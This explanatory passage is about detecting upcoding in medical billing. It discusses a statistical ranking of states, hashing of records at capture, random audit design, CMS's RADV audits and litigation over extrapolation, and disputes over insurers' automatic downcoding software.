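Chang and colleagues also applied the method to 37,893 people in traditional Medicare, treating each state as one organisation. They ranked the states by how often patients received a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, after adjusting for demographics and diagnoses from 2018. They had no known answers to check the ranking against, so they compared it with 104 statistics about each state's health care.

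Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which researchers have long suspected of upcoding more. But the correlations were weak, from 0.22 to 0.29, and only one of the five was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Among 104 unrelated statistics, about five would have p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The paper acknowledges that most of these correlations aren't significant and that differences in the quality of care could explain them.

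The data were also poorly suited to the test. A state doesn't decide how to code, and its hospitals and doctors have different incentives. Traditional Medicare gives doctors little reason to add a diabetes code. Private insurers' claims would have been a better test, but they are not widely available.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of this ranking with real audit results. The closest follow-up is a set of estimates by Zapzalka and colleagues, whose team includes everyone who worked on the ranking, but these use a different method and also have no known answers to be checked against. Both methods can mistake more complete recording for gaming, so a payer could use a high rank to decide whose charts to read first but not whom to penalise.

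### Reading the record

In the D10 example, auditors who read the charts behind the 48 flagged claims could clear the 12 honest ones and reject the 36 false ones, if the charts were reliable. But a doctor may have treated a real complication without recording it, or recorded one that the patient never had. Two auditors may also read the same ambiguous note differently.

Asking for more evidence changes what a manipulator has to fake. Finlayson and colleagues describe how this might escalate if an insurer paid for removing a mole only when software classified a photograph of it as cancerous. Fraudsters might first send photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer began checking that each picture came from the right patient, the fraudsters might start altering the pixels of genuine pictures.

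### A fingerprint taken at capture

Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a hash, or "fingerprint", of the data to expose this last kind of tampering. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. It is always the same for the same file, so a different hash shows that the file has changed, even if only by one pixel or digit.

1. The camera or laboratory machine records the data, and a program immediately calculates the hash.
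2. The program stores the hash where the provider can't replace it.
3. When the payer receives the file, it calculates the hash again and compares the two.

If someone has changed a laboratory value from 11.2 to 8.2 in the meantime, the hashes differ. The comparison doesn't show who made the change or why. Doctors sometimes correct records for good reasons, so the system would need to keep each version with its own hash and an explanation of the change.

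A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the machine recorded it. The hash will still match if a photograph shows the wrong patient's mole, a blood sample was mislabeled, or a doctor entered a false D40 code in the chart at the start. Hashes therefore protect measurements better than diagnosis codes, which a person usually assigns after the patient has left. An auditor could use a laboratory result with a matching hash as independent evidence about a code, but the hospital would first need systems to create the hashes and store them securely.

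### Random audits

Every check so far leaves some claims unexamined. In the D10 example, four of the 52 claims that passed the treatment check were false. A payer that audits only flagged claims will miss those four, and if it trains its next model on the audit results, that model will learn to classify such claims as honest.

A random audit gives every claim a chance of selection, including those the payer has already approved. Providers can't learn which claims to avoid, and the payer gets an estimate of how much its other checks miss. But a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 2 percent of claims are false, a sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of containing none. Most of the providers in the sample will also have to produce records for honest claims.

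A payer can reduce this burden by auditing suspicious claims more often than others, as long as it knows each claim's chance of selection. Suppose it audits half of the flagged claims and one in twenty of the rest. It can then estimate the total number of false claims by counting each one it finds in the first group twice and each one in the second 20 times. Such a programme may still deter few providers, because the false D80 in the earlier example stayed profitable until the chance of detection reached 25 percent.

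### Government audits of private insurers

CMS uses a programme called Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) to audit the diagnoses that private Medicare insurers report. Auditors check a sample of members for diagnoses that their medical records don't support. The amount of money at stake depends mostly on whether CMS may extrapolate the sample's error rate to everyone the contract covers.

Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* (2025) gives the example of a $1 billion contract. If records support 95 percent of the sampled conditions, extrapolation would let CMS recover $50 million, although this is a simplification because part of the payment depends on age and sex. Without extrapolation, CMS recovers only the overpayments for members in the sample. If the contract covered 80,000 people and the auditors checked 200,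 CMS would recover about $125,000, which an insurer could treat as a minor business expense.

In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the 2023 rule that allowed extrapolation. According to WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025), the court found that CMS had violated rulemaking procedure, in a dispute that had already lasted 15 years. Health Management Associates' *Tending the Embers* (2026) stresses that the court did not call extrapolation itself illegal. CMS could therefore win its appeal or reissue the policy through the proper procedure.

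CMS has meanwhile continued the audits. In January, after months of discussing insurers' concerns about the programme, it sent them a memo, Ferraina (2026), *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* (2026) concludes that CMS made some practical adjustments but was largely going ahead with faster audits of payments for 2020 to 2024. Insurers in the 2020 audit had until 28 August 2026 to submit medical records, according to Mondaq's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026). When CMS set that deadline in March, it had not decided whether to extrapolate the results. Any penalty would come more than six years after the payment, which makes it a weak deterrent.

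In November 2026 CMS proposed further changes to RADV, which it estimates could recover an average of about $9 billion in overpayments for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). Recovering that much would probably require extrapolation. The changes are part of a broader proposed rule against fraud, which CMS expects to save $90 billion over ten years, according to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026). CMS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

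The proposed rule would also require private Medicare plans to tell CMS about suspected fraud and any provider whose payments they suspend over credible allegations. *CMS issues proposed rule on program integrity for Medicare, MA, Medicaid, CHIP* (2026), from the pharmacists' association NCPA, notes that in 2018 the department's inspector general recommended central reporting of fraud. Pooled reports could make providers easier to compare, because a hospital that spreads false codes across five insurers may look ordinary to each of them.

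The inspector general runs separate audits of the same insurers. In September 2026 it reported that two plans, HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, had received almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). Unsupported diagnoses alone don't establish intent, although the headline uses the word "upcoding."

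### When insurers reduce payment automatically

Government auditors read records and may take years to demand money back. Some commercial insurers instead use software to reduce payments immediately, a practice known as downcoding. Insurers say they do this to correct upcoding by providers without the cost of reviewing every chart.

In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association objects that these programs often cut payment for care already delivered without anyone reading the medical documentation. Providers then have to pay for appeals, and insurers often reverse their decisions. The association also accuses the insurers of inconsistency, because some describe their members as sicker when this raises their own payments. It has asked Congress and the administration to stop systematic reductions.

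The association gives no figure for how often appeals succeed, and such a figure wouldn't measure the software's accuracy anyway, because providers tend to appeal their strongest cases. A low number of appeals doesn't show that the software is accurate either. Suppose an insurer cuts its payments for 1,000 visits by $40 each, and the records would have justified full payment for 700 of them. The insurer has withheld $28,000 that it owes. If each appeal takes $50 of staff time, providers would lose money by contesting any single cut, so they may file no appeals even though the software was wrong 700 times.

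Automatic reductions can also worsen the behaviour they target. If the software lowers every high-level visit by one level, a provider that exaggerates by one level still receives the correct amount, while an honest one is underpaid. Software that compares providers may penalise those with the sickest patients, as in the example of the two insurers.

A provider can contest a reduction effectively only if it knows the reason. The notice should identify the code that the insurer changed, the rule or comparison behind the change, and the records that would reverse it. Someone who reads those records should decide the appeal. Providers should also be able to contest many similar reductions together, so that small amounts are worth pursuing. Detailed reasons help a manipulator learn what the software accepts, but an insurer can limit this by naming the missing evidence without revealing the software's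 score or threshold.

Chang and colleagues recommend first testing their ranking method alongside existing audits, without acting on its results. They worry that some organisations are less able than others to answer an accusation. Insurers could test downcoding software in the same way, by recording which payments it would cut and having reviewers check a random sample of the corresponding charts before letting it cut any payments.
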